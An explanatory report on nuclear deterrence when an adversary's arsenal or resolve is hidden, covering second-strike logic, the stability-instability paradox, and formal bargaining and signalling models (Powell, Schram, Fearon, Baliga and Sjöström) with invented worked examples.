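# Deterrence When an Adversary's Capabilities Are Hidden or Uncertain

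## How nuclear deterrence is meant to work, and what an adversary can hide

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. American strategists worked out most of the theory between 1945 and the mid-1960s, and their first aim was to prevent nuclear war. Whether nuclear weapons also prevent conventional war is less settled, and states that have them have come under conventional attack. Their rivals have often had to guess how many weapons they held, whether those weapons would survive a first strike, and what would lead a government to use them. Gavin (2026) notes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that analysts increasingly use ideas first developed for nuclear weapons to judge other military technologies, including artificial intelligence.

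### Punishment, denial and the second strike

A defender can discourage an attack in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would make the attacker lose more than it gained, even if the attack succeeded. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, for instance by stationing enough troops at the border to stop it. The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the two in 1959, as Yamashita describes in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. An attacker can expect a defender to resist on the ground, so the threat behind denial is highly believable, though the damage is modest. Nuclear punishment would do far more damage, but the defender might well hesitate to inflict it, especially if the attacker could strike back with nuclear weapons.

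Wirtz (2018) argues in *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?* that nuclear threats differ from conventional ones because the target can do so little about them. A conventional force has to fight its way through the opponent's army, and battles are so hard to predict that an optimistic attacker can usually find some reason to hope for success. A one-megaton warhead bursting in the air over a city would promptly kill about half the people within five miles, regardless of what was happening at the front. Yamashita takes the opposite view, that the damage from punishment is harder to estimate than the outcome of a battle. The two accounts can be reconciled because the effect of a warhead that arrives is predictable, but it is hard to know how many would arrive.

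That number depends on what an enemy could destroy beforehand. Counterforce attacks target an adversary's weapons and command systems, not its cities. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Early in the Cold War, American officials worried that they lacked it, even though the United States had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union (428 to 25 in 1951). In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that a government committee did not establish until 1957 that deterrence rested on the *recognised* ability of a retaliatory force to survive, and that the American force's survival was not assured. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which circulated in Washington the following year, made the same case and warned that deterrence "is not automatic".

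The remedy was to make the weapons harder to hit. The United States kept some of its bombers in the air, put quick-launching missiles in dispersed, hardened silos, and sent other missiles to sea in Polaris submarines. In the 1960s planners wanted enough surviving force to destroy 70 percent of Soviet industry and kill 30 percent of the population. According to Wirtz, they designed the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines so that each could do this alone, even after a Soviet attack.

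When both sides have a second-strike capability, neither gains by striking first, a situation called strategic stability. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to fire them early, so each side is safer if the other's weapons are also secure. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviets building forces that could survive an attack.

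The term is also used more loosely. In his chapter of the Colby and Gerson volume, James Acton reports three meanings: the absence of incentives to strike first or build up arms, the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states, and peaceful relations in general. Switching between them causes much confusion, since two states can be stable in the narrow sense and still be at war. Gavin raises a deeper objection. The early strategists feared wars that military technology would cause by itself, and they took their examples from Pearl Harbor and the crisis of July 1914. Historians now see both wars mainly as the result of deliberate political choices. If they are right, secure arsenals remove one cause of war but not the political ones.

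### The stability-instability paradox

The stability-instability paradox is the claim that a stable nuclear balance makes smaller conventional wars more likely. Snyder made this argument in 1965. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* quotes him as writing that the more stable the nuclear balance, "the lower the stability of the overall balance at its lower levels of violence".

Suppose each of two rivals could absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the other. Answering a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons would then be suicidal, because the invader would retaliate in kind. The invader knows this and discounts the threat. Nuclear weapons still deter nuclear attack, but in a conventional conflict the two states stand roughly where they would if neither had any, and the one with the stronger army is free to use it. Snyder had Europe in mind. The members of NATO, the Western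 alliance, believed they were weaker on the ground than the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and relied on an American nuclear threat to make up the difference. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, that threat no longer seemed credible.

Western strategists disagreed about how much this mattered. Some wanted the United States to be able to destroy enough Soviet weapons to survive a nuclear war, which would make its threat to start one believable again but would also give Moscow reason to fear a first strike. Others accepted that American cities would stay vulnerable and wanted options for limited nuclear strikes. A third group thought both efforts unnecessary because they believed even a slight risk of all-out war would deter an invader. The Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe, but this is weak evidence for the third view because scholars still dispute whether the Soviet Union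 wanted to invade.

The stability-instability paradox took on a second meaning when it was applied to South Asia. Pakistan has a weaker army than India, yet in the years after both countries acquired nuclear weapons, it increased its support for insurgents in India and its probing of the front line in Kashmir. S. Paul Kapur pointed out that Snyder's logic cannot explain this. If nuclear escalation were unlikely, India could answer any provocation with its superior army, and Pakistan would have to be careful. Pakistan's behaviour makes sense only if a large conventional war might well turn nuclear and India holds back for that reason. Snyder's version therefore assumes that a nuclear reply is improbable, while Kapur's assumes that it is a real possibility, so citing a border clash as proof of "the paradox" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which version it supports.

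Both versions are open to doubt. Kurita notes that Pakistan fought low-level conflicts against India long before it had the bomb. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, argues that leaders rarely reason in the way the paradox implies. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, John F. Kennedy worried less about the first step of escalation than about the fourth and fifth. McCallion also finds few conventional wars between nuclear powers, the main example being the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan.

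Much of the paradox, however, concerns limited attack, a use of force short of outright war and small enough, in aims or means, that the attacker expects no nuclear reply. It may be a raid on a disputed border, an operation by irregular forces, or pressure on a minor partner of the nuclear state. Wirtz observes that a challenger can proceed by small steps, none of which clearly crosses the line that would bring retaliation.

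### Five things a state can hide

So far each side has known what the other has. In practice a government can conceal, or leave in doubt, five different things about its nuclear forces:

1. Whether a weapon exists at all. Israel has what specialists call an opaque arsenal: other governments believe that it has nuclear weapons, and it does not acknowledge them.
2. How many there are. An attacker confident of destroying ten missiles needs to know whether there is an eleventh.
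3. Whether they work. A warhead may never have had a full test, or a missile may fail in flight, and the owner may not be sure either.
4. Whether an enemy can find and destroy them. This depends on two secrets held by different governments: where the owner keeps its weapons, and how well its rival can track them.
5. When their owner would use them. The historian Avner Cohen has suggested four triggers for Israel: a major incursion into its cities, the loss of its air force, large-scale air attacks on its civilians, and the use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons against its cities. An attacker has to guess how firm such lines are.

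The existence, number, reliability and survivability of a state's nuclear weapons are facts about what it has. The triggers for using them concern what it would do, which its own leaders may not know until they face the decision. Wirtz similarly distinguishes capability from credibility, and argues that nuclear threats have strong capability behind them but are often not very credible, because retaliation would be far out of proportion to most disputes.

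The effect of secrecy on deterrence depends on what is hidden. A threat that nobody suspects cannot deter anyone, although suspicion alone may give some protection (deterrence by doubt). Submarines show most clearly why it matters what is kept secret. The major nuclear powers are known to have missile submarines, but they hide where the boats are. An enemy is therefore certain of retaliation and unable to prevent it, which is why CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* treats these submarines as the main guarantor of the second strike. Most analysts regard this kind of hiding as stabilising.

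If one side has a hidden means of destroying submarines, it may come to think that a first strike could succeed, while the other side still believes its force is safe and does nothing to protect it. If the other side finds out, it may decide that it must use its missiles early or lose them. The Diplomat's *SSBNs and Strategic Stability in the Second Nuclear Age* (2014) argues more generally that deterrence is in danger when one competitor has an invulnerable force and the other feels insecure.

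A state with such a technique also has little reason to advertise it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a trade-off in which revealing a secret capability can bring political advantage, while concealing it protects its value in war. Such a technique is plausible. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the United States had important successes in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts acknowledged. *Fluid Foundations* raises the concern that better sensors could make the oceans even more transparent.

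### The attacker's test

A simple inequality shows when such doubts should change an attacker's mind. Let G be what the attacker expects to gain, after allowing for the ordinary costs of fighting and the chance of defeat. Let q be the chance that the target has a working weapon that would survive to be used, s the chance that the target would use it in reply to this particular attack, and L the loss if it did. The attacker goes ahead if

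G > q × s × L

Denial reduces G on the left-hand side, while punishment acts on the right-hand side. Doubt about what an adversary has is represented by q, and doubt about whether it would use it by s. Yamashita describes a similar test, devised by the political scientist Alexander George, in which the attacker gets its gain only if no retaliation follows. The two tests differ only slightly when the chance of retaliation is small.

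Here are two invented cases, both with L = 1,000. One is a border raid, with little to gain and almost no chance of a nuclear reply (G = 1, s = 0.0002). The other is an invasion, with much more at stake on both sides (G = 50, s = 0.3).

| | Gain | Expected loss if q = 1 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border raid | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Invasion | 50 | 300 | 150 | 30 |

The raid goes ahead in every column. Even a complete inventory of the target's arsenal would not change the planners' decision, because s is too low to deter them. The arsenal matters more for the invasion, though perhaps less than expected. Any q above one sixth deters, so the invader must be more than five-sixths sure that the target has no usable weapon for the attack to look worthwhile. More generally, q can change the decision only where s × L is larger than G, and the threshold is then G divided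 by s × L. Hiding or revealing weapons should therefore have the most effect on large attacks and very little on small ones.

This illustrative example leaves out accidental escalation, through which even a small raid might end in a nuclear war that nobody chose. It also treats L as fixed, although a larger surviving arsenal would do more damage. Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, used similar sums and warned that the numbers in them are arbitrary and that there is little evidence that leaders decide this way. He also noted that if nuclear retaliation is infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero should deter everything. By the same reasoning, nobody who thinks death infinitely bad would board an aeroplane. Since people do fly, Vick concluded that they treat very small probabilities as zero. If attackers do the same, a threat with a tiny s is weaker than the formula implies,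 however large L is.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody can observe q or s directly, so researchers have to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence. They can use formal models, of which the inequality is a very crude one, to establish what follows from a set of assumptions, and sometimes to show that a plausible argument does not follow, but not to establish whether real governments meet the assumptions. They can also use statistical studies to compare many pairs of states over many years and find out whether nuclear-armed states suffer fewer attacks or only smaller ones. But nuclear rivalries are few and differ greatly, as Kurita stresses. Researchers also have to decide how to code a concealed arsenal, and they often do so with knowledge that the rival lacked at the time.

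One clear case of a limited attack on a nuclear-armed state is enough to show that nuclear weapons do not deter everything. Such cases are much less useful for showing how many attacks the weapons prevented, because there is rarely a record of why a war did not happen. Archives sometimes reveal the reasons, but only years later and mostly from governments that open their files. Wargame organisers can change what the players know and watch what they do, although the players are not risking their own cities. Researchers can use forecasts and arguments about AI to identify the conditions under which nuclear lessons would apply to it, but so far there is very little history to test them against.

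## Models of limited war under nuclear risk

In the attacker's test, s stood for the chance that the target would respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. If that response has to be deliberate, s ought to be close to zero for a small stake such as a border district, because an attacker with a second-strike capability would hit back. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats this as the central problem of the theory. Each side can make the harm from any war outweigh the gains, but only by bringing about its own destruction, so it is not obvious why the two arsenals don't cancel each other out.

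Schelling got around the problem by dropping the assumption that someone has to decide to start a nuclear war. A government can credibly enter a crisis or limited war that might get out of control, for example through a false alarm or an officer who exceeds his orders. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and compared it to rocking a boat. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to capsize the boat and drown everyone aboard, but a passenger who starts rocking it is harder to ignore. On this view, troops can help deter an invasion even if they would lose, because fighting them exposes the invader to some risk of a far larger war.

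### Brinkmanship as a contest of resolve

Strategists call this kind of contest brinkmanship: each side raises the shared risk, or tolerates it, until one backs down or events run out of control. Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. Suppose a government would gain 10 by prevailing, lose 10 by backing down and lose 1,000 in a nuclear exchange. Holding on is worthwhile as long as the risk r satisfies

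(1 − r) × 10 − r × 1,000 > −10

which means any risk below about 2 percent. If prevailing and backing down each mattered ten times as much, the limit would be about 18 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why equal arsenals need not cancel out: the state that cares more about the dispute can hold on longer.

If both governments know which of them is more resolute, no crisis occurs, because the less resolute one can see that it would eventually have to give way and does so before running any risk. Brinkmanship crises therefore require uncertainty about resolve, which is doubt about what an adversary would do. This doubt can be severe even when each side knows exactly what weapons the other has.

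Powell argues that cautious leaders can engage in brinkmanship, in reply to some critics who object that it seems to require gamblers and that leaders in nuclear crises have been cautious. A government may dislike every step that raises the risk of war and still take it because backing down looks worse. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could start without either side deliberately choosing it, accepted some risk of it, and manipulated that risk to limit Soviet options.

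### Powell's 2015 model

Military strength plays almost no part in the standard account of brinkmanship. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, attributes this mainly to the account's assumptions, since leaders in some actual crises faced a trade-off between power and risk. Sending more troops improves the chance of winning on the ground but also makes the war more likely to get out of control.

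In his model, the challenger decides how much conventional force to use, and the defender then chooses how much nuclear risk the fighting will carry. The defender can raise or lower this risk without changing its chance of winning the conventional war. The *Appendix for "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025), a supplement to the rival model described below, gives raising the alert level of nuclear forces as a real-world example.

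Powell's main result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. The model also yields a version of the stability-instability paradox. When using more force raises nuclear risk steeply, highly violent conflict becomes less likely and low-level conflict more likely. This is consistent with both versions of the paradox in the previous section: Snyder's claim that a stable nuclear balance makes large conventional wars easier to start, and Kapur's claim that a dangerous balance can encourage small provocations.

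A challenger would like to escape the trade-off. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a limited conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed state, and that one condition is that the challenger has an option that would succeed militarily without crossing the escalation threshold it has set itself. Whether such an option exists depends on the particular target and terrain, and cannot be determined from Powell's model.

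### Schram's model, step by step

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, takes the dial away from the defender. Nuclear risk now depends on how long the war lasts, and the defender influences it only through the size of its conventional forces. Two nuclear-armed states dispute an asset that matters to both, though not enough for either to launch a nuclear attack on purpose. The game runs as follows:

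1. The defender chooses its conventional forces. The model expresses them as p, the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. A higher p costs more.
2. The challenger sees p and decides whether to challenge. If it does not, the defender keeps the asset.
3. If the challenger goes ahead, the defender either yields the asset or fights for it.
4. A war continues until the defender wins, the challenger wins, or a nuclear exchange ends it.

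Two rates govern the last step. The nuclear rate, n, is the chance per unit of time that a war still under way ends in a nuclear exchange. It is higher for states with accident-prone warning systems or with officers who can launch on their own authority, and it is zero in a world without nuclear weapons. The conventional rate is α / (p(1 − p)), where α sets how quickly wars end by ordinary means. Since p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, evenly matched armies fight the longest wars. The chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is the nuclear rate divided by the sum of the two:

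n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

If n = 0.1 and α = 0.25, the conventional rate at p = 0.5 is 1, so the chance of a nuclear exchange is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent. At p = 0.9 the conventional rate rises to about 2.8, the chance of a nuclear exchange falls to 3.5 percent, and the expected length of the war falls from 0.91 to 0.35 units of time. A defender with only a 10 percent chance of winning also faces a 3.5 percent risk, because the expected length of the war is the same.

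### When nuclear risk helps the defender

To deter a challenge, the defender's forces have to meet two conditions. The defender must be willing to fight, or the challenger can take the asset unopposed. War must also be unattractive to the challenger. Schram derives a minimum p for each:

- The defender will fight if p is at least 1 − αv<sub>D</sub> / (c<sub>D</sub> + nN<sub>D</sub>).
- The challenger will stay out, expecting a fight, if p is at least αv<sub>C</sub> / (c<sub>C</sub> + nN<sub>C</sub>).

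Here v is the value of the asset, c is the cost of conventional fighting per unit of time, N is the loss from a nuclear exchange, and the subscripts mark the defender and the challenger. Deterrence requires the higher of the two minimums. A higher nuclear risk, n, makes war worse for both sides, which raises the first minimum and lowers the second.

This can go either way, as two invented disputes show. In both, α = 0.25, and each side has c = 10 and N = 50. The asset is worth 36 to each side in the first dispute and 12 in the second.

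| | Minimum p for the defender to fight | Minimum p for the challenger to stay out | p needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stake, n = 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| High stake, n = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Low stake, n = 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Low stake, n = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Over the high stake, the defender would fight anyway, so nuclear risk helps deter the challenger and the defender can manage with a smaller army. Over the low stake, the difficulty is the defender's own reluctance to fight, which nuclear risk increases and only better odds on the battlefield can offset. (Only the product of n and N matters here, so replacing the nuclear loss of 50 with 5,000 and using n = 0.001 gives the same table.) Even over the high stake, raising the risk beyond n = 0.16, where the two minimums meet, increases the forces the defender needs.

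Schram thinks West Germany fits the high-stake case. Both blocs cared a great deal about it, so without nuclear weapons the West would have needed a larger and more expensive army to protect it. He puts many Cold War disputes in Asia, Africa and Latin America in the other category. In Vietnam, for instance, using tactical nuclear weapons might have raised the danger of all-out nuclear war so much that the United States would have needed even more conventional forces to be willing to keep fighting. The same reasoning counts against the Eisenhower administration's attempt to save money on troops by relying on nuclear threats. That attempt left the United States with fewer conventional options and perhaps also raised the nuclear risk of using them.

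This seriously qualifies the idea that nuclear weapons can substitute for an army, although the historical examples are illustrations and not tests. Nobody has measured v, n or α for Vietnam, and a reader who valued the stakes differently could put the dispute in the other category.

### Fewer wars, some of them more decisive

In Schram's model, more nuclear risk never increases the number of wars. As the risk rises, the defender expects less from fighting, and there are fewer force levels at which it would fight and the challenger would still attack. This result supports the claim that nuclear weapons have helped keep the peace between great powers.

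But some of that peace comes from surrender. Schram counts any challenge as a failure of deterrence, even if the defender responds by giving up the asset, and such failures can become more common as nuclear risk rises. In the low-stake example, a defender that was willing to accept p = 0.7 might not accept 0.8, and the challenger would then take the asset without fighting. A historian counting wars would record this as a success for nuclear deterrence, even though the defender had lost the asset.

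The wars that still occur tend to be shorter. A defender that was going to fight with a strong force has reason to strengthen it and finish sooner. One that was going to fight with a weak force may commit even less, which also shortens the war. Near p = 0.5, the effects work against each other, and small changes in force have little effect on the war's length.

Powell's model predicts only restraint because it assumes that more force always means more nuclear risk. Powell and Schram disagree about whether an overwhelming deployment makes escalation more likely, by alarming the enemy, or less likely, by ending the fighting before anything can go wrong. Schram accepts that Powell's account fits the Kargil War, but cites India's 2019 deployment in Kashmir and the Soviet invasion of Hungary as cases that fit his own.

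### Hungary, 1956

In late October 1956 Hungarian revolutionaries overthrew much of the country's communist leadership, and Imre Nagy became prime minister. Soviet leaders considered negotiating with him, then changed their minds. In early November about 30,000 Soviet troops encircled Budapest and crushed the revolution within eight days. Western intervention was at least conceivable. The Eisenhower administration had spoken publicly of "rolling back" Soviet influence in Eastern Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that the crisis might spread and lead to a confrontation.

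Schram treats the Soviet Union as the defender of the existing order and the West as the potential challenger. The size of the Soviet force gave Moscow a high p, which made Western intervention unattractive and would have kept any war short. He suggests that nuclear risk may have been one reason Moscow used so much force. Nikita Khrushchev's son later asked him why the Americans had not intervened, and Khrushchev replied that "everything happened so quickly" that they possibly had no time.

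The Hungarian case is suggestive at best. Khrushchev's remark explains why the United States did not act, but not why he moved fast, and, as Schram acknowledges, a government has many reasons to end a revolt quickly. The case also fits the theory only loosely, because Schram derives the result about decisive force for disputes in which challenger and defender fight each other. In Hungary the West stayed out, and Soviet troops fought Hungarians, who are not in the model. Hungary does show that a nuclear-armed state can respond to a dangerous crisis with overwhelming force, which is hard to explain with any theory that predicts only restraint. Better evidence for Schram's explanation would be a Soviet document from those weeks recommending a larger force to shorten a possible war with the West.

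### How much depends on the assumptions

Much of Schram's argument depends on the link between long wars and nuclear risk, and he has reasonable grounds for it. In each extra week of fighting, a warning system could fail or a pilot could misread a map, and a long campaign may lead one side to attack command systems that the other also needs for its nuclear forces. Most of the studies he cites also find that evenly matched opponents fight for longer, though he notes an exception.

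However, a quick war can be dangerous for a different reason. Lieber and Press observe in *Foreign Affairs* that many countries now rely on nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces. Such a country might be most tempted to use them when its army is collapsing. In the worked example, n is 0.1 in both wars, and the lopsided war, at p = 0.9, is safer. If the prospect of a rout pushed n above about 0.28 in that war alone, it would become the more dangerous one. Schram excludes deliberate nuclear use by limiting the model to stakes that are not existential, but a war over a province can become a war for survival if the winning army keeps advancing. According to the appendix, if more force always brought more nuclear risk, the prediction about decisive wars would fail, but his other main results would hold.

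Letting the challenger arm is a bigger problem because it could reverse the result about low stakes, according to the appendix. If the challenger has built up a large force and the defender gives way, a rise in nuclear risk makes the defender even less willing to fight, so the challenger may get the same result with a smaller army. The defender would then need fewer troops to reach any given p, and this could outweigh the increase in the p it needs. In real rivalries both sides usually arm, so the safest reading is that nuclear risk *can* increase the need for conventional forces, not that it generally does.

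Other changes to the model matter less. If the defender can choose n as well as p, it raises the risk when it needs to frighten the challenger and lowers it when its own willingness to fight is in doubt, so it can deter in more situations. Most of the results still hold when bargaining is added, although Schram only partly recovers the result about fewer wars. The model cannot describe some famous crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, where the nuclear risk arose without a conventional war. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) distinguishes four types of crisis and argues that no single model is right for all of them, which seems a sensible way to treat both Powell's model and Schram's.

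### Adding doubt about resolve

In the main version of the game, each side knows everything about the other, including how much it values the asset. Schram also considers an extension where the defender's valuation is either high or low and only the defender knows which. A defender that cares little may then bluff by deploying the same forces as one that cares a lot, even though it would give way if challenged. A resolute defender may respond by deploying more than it would otherwise need, up to a level that a bluffer would not find worth the money. The challenger infers from the larger force that the defender is resolute, and stays out.

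The earlier results still hold in the extension, which also differs from Powell's 2015 model in how defenders can prove their resolve. In Powell's model, a defender signals resolve by raising the nuclear risk, which has no downside for the defender unless war breaks out. A bluffer can do that just as easily, so resolute defenders can prove their resolve only by fighting some of the time. Schram's defender pays for its troops whether or not there is a war, so it can prove its resolve in peacetime.

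In this extension, the challenger is uncertain only about how much the defender cares. It still knows p, the defender's chance of winning, and n, the nuclear risk. The troops signal resolve only because the challenger can see them. The appendix counts visibility as an advantage of conventional forces, since a government could falsely claim to have put its nuclear weapons on a hair trigger. A state that hides its strength cannot prove its resolve this way, and its rival must also guess at p.

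## Models of hidden strength: when secrecy causes war and when it prevents it

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should be able to agree on that result beforehand and avoid the fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that one obstacle is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Other theorists have reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a weak state is safer when its rivals are unsure of its capabilities. These results rest on different assumptions, so which one applies to a given rivalry depends on which assumptions fit it.

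### Why rivals do not compare notes

Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each values war at $30, and any split that gives each more than $30 is better than fighting. In the extreme case that Fearon describes, both are certain of victory. Each then values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Milder optimism can still leave room for a deal, because a deal avoids the cost of fighting. With these numbers, a deal is impossible only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent.

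Fully rational governments with the same information should make the same estimate of how a war would go, so if they disagree, one must know something the other does not. Each should also distrust its own estimate, since it knows that the other has secrets too. Both would gain by pooling what they know, so a theory of war has to explain why they don't.

Doubt about resolve raises the same puzzle, even when the two sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose state A can seize part of a territory worth 100, and B must then accept the loss or fight a war that each has an even chance of winning. War would cost A 10. It would cost B either 10 or 40, and A thinks these equally likely. If A leaves B with 40, B will accept either way and A gets 60. If A leaves B with only 10, B accepts if war would cost it 40 and fights if it would cost 10. A then has an even chance of getting 90 or a war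 worth 40 to it, an average of 65. So A takes the larger share and accepts a 50 percent risk of war. If war would cost A 30, the average would fall to 55 and A would settle for the smaller share.

These numbers are invented, but Fearon shows that whenever A's own costs are not too large, its best choice carries some risk of war. B can't remove the risk by announcing that it would fight, because it would make the same announcement if it were bluffing. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning had little effect. Costly actions such as mobilising troops or stationing them abroad are more convincing than announcements, as in Schram's model, but some of them make war more likely.

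His example of hidden strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their largely untested army. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea or Manchuria during months of negotiation because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan had no good way to correct this belief. Russia would not have believed claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

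In 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, cites this as one of several cases in which leaders credibly revealed their strength with little sacrifice. He argues that strong and weak states may both prefer to hide their strength even when disclosure would be believable and require no sacrifice. If so, better means of proof, such as satellite photographs or visits by foreign officers, would not be enough to end secrecy.

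### Secrets that states create for themselves

Unlike the states in Fearon's model, which have secrets from the start, the two states in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) begin with none. Each chooses how much to invest in military capacity, then they bargain, and if bargaining fails they fight a war whose outcome depends on these investments. Across a large class of such models, the states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

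In a simplified version of the argument, suppose everyone expected a state to buy 100 tanks. Its rival would offer terms good enough to satisfy a state with 100 tanks, and there would be no war. But if the rival cannot see the purchases, it can respond only to what it expects, so the state could buy 50 tanks, receive the same terms and save the money. If the rival expected only 50, it would offer worse terms, and the state could gain by secretly buying 100 and fighting. The state would have a reason to depart from any number its rival could predict, so its purchases have to be unpredictable.

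This would explain why governments spend so much on secrecy and why they often disagree about the military balance. It also suggests that a one-off exchange of information would not help for long, because both sides would then have reason to create new secrets. Fey, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, shows that rational learning can even raise the risk of war, because news about the military balance changes what each side expects from a war and therefore what it demands.

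### Deterrence by doubt

Deterrence by doubt occurs when a potential attacker holds back because it cannot rule out that its target is armed. The economist Joel Sobel modelled this in 1992. According to Baliga and Sjöström's summary in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Sobel found that ambiguity benefits weak countries by protecting them from attack, while strong countries dislike it because it prevents them from taking advantage of the weak.

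This protection is fragile if a state can prove what weapons it has. If showing them always made an attack less likely, every armed state would invite inspectors, and an attacker would conclude that any state that refused them was unarmed. Economists call this unravelling. Doubt can survive only if some armed states have a reason to hide their weapons.

Sobel also took each country's weapons as given. Baliga and Sjöström let the weak country decide whether to acquire them, which changes the case for inspections. Their game has two players, a big power that everyone knows to be armed and a small power that starts without advanced weapons. It runs as follows:

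1. Each side privately learns something about itself: the big power learns how much it would gain by attacking, and the small power learns whether it is "normal" or "crazy". A crazy small power might, for instance, pass weapons to terrorists.
2. The big power sends a message, which costs nothing and commits it to nothing.
3. The small power decides whether to invest in weapons. The investment may fail, and only the small power finds out whether it has.
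4. The small power admits inspectors or refuses them. The inspectors never make mistakes, and a visit costs the small power a little.
5. The big power decides whether to attack.

The table shows the payoffs, leaving out the costs of investment and inspection. The big power gains *a* from attacking but suffers damage *c* if the small power turns out to be armed. If it leaves an armed small power alone, it suffers a smaller expected harm *d*, since the weapons might later be used against it or sold. The small power loses *h* if it is attacked, but being armed reduces that loss by *g*.

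| | Small power is armed | Small power is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | Big power: a − c; small power: −h + g | Big power: a; small power: −h |
| Big power holds back | Big power: −d; small power: 0, or more if crazy | Both: 0 |

Let q be the big power's estimate of the chance that the small power is armed. Attacking is worth a − qc on average, and holding back is worth −qd. The big power therefore attacks if

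a > q(c − d)

This is the attacker's test from the start of the report with two changes. The target always uses its weapons if attacked, so s equals 1, and the loss is smaller because an attack also removes the threat. With the invented values a = 2, c = 12 and d = 2, the right-hand side is 10q, which reaches 2 when q is 0.2. A 20 percent chance that the target is armed is therefore enough to deter this attacker.

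### What changes when inspectors tell the truth

Suppose inspectors visit the same target. If they find weapons, the attacker gets −10 from attacking and −2 from holding back, so it holds back. If they find none, it gets 2 from attacking and 0 from holding back, so it attacks. The target was safe when the attacker had to guess, but now it has an 80 percent chance of being attacked.

Inspections raise the attacker's average payoff from −0.4 to 1.2 if the chance that the target is armed stays at 20 percent. But a target that expects inspectors has a much stronger reason to arm, because it can no longer rely on the attacker's uncertainty for protection. If the chance that it is armed rises to 80 percent, the attacker's average payoff falls to −1.2, which is worse than the −0.4 it would get without inspections. With these numbers, inspections benefit the attacker only if they leave the chance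 that the target is armed below 60 percent.

Inspections can do harm only because the big power cannot credibly promise to spare a target that turns out to be unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström argue that a big power that does without inspections in effect commits itself not to attack an unarmed country, which makes the country less likely to arm.

Some attackers don't need to know whether the small power is armed. A dove, for whom a is negative, doesn't want to attack even an unarmed country. A hawk, for whom a is greater than c − d, attacks even a country that it knows to be armed. Only an opportunist, for whom a is between 0 and c − d (10 in the example), changes its decision when it learns the truth. Doves and hawks both want the small power to be unarmed, so neither has a reason to ask for inspections that would encourage it to arm.

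### Why an armed state may still keep quiet

Revealing a successful weapons programme normally deters an opportunist, but it can provoke an attack if the big power also infers that the small power is crazy. Suppose 5 percent of small powers are crazy, and that the big power loses 21 by leaving weapons with a crazy one and 1 by leaving them with a normal one. The average loss is 2, as before. If the big power became certain that an armed target was crazy, it would attack whenever a exceeded 12 − 21, or −9. Nearly all doves meet that condition, so revealing the weapons would make an attack much more likely.

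The big power might well draw this conclusion if it expects armed countries to stay silent. A crazy small power gains more than a normal one from escaping attack with its weapons intact, so it has more reason to reveal them. But if the big power expects every armed country to admit inspectors, normal countries will do so, and showing weapons carries no stigma. The same payoffs can therefore support either general secrecy or general openness.

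A country may also have reason to hide its weapons to avoid being attacked, regardless of what the weapons reveal about their owner. Some big powers may have no wish to attack an unarmed country but would attack an armed one to remove the threat. Baliga and Sjöström call this kind of attacker a tough dove. Penalties less drastic than an attack can also give a country reason to hide its weapons. A North Korean vice foreign minister once told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against his country if a report said it already had nuclear weapons. Israel's ambiguity about its weapons may serve a similar purpose.

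### Full disclosure and full ambiguity

Baliga and Sjöström focus on cases where the small power would arm if it could not hide its weakness. The game then has an equilibrium with full disclosure, in which armed countries admit inspectors and the big power treats a refusal as proof of weakness. Both normal and crazy small powers always invest in weapons.

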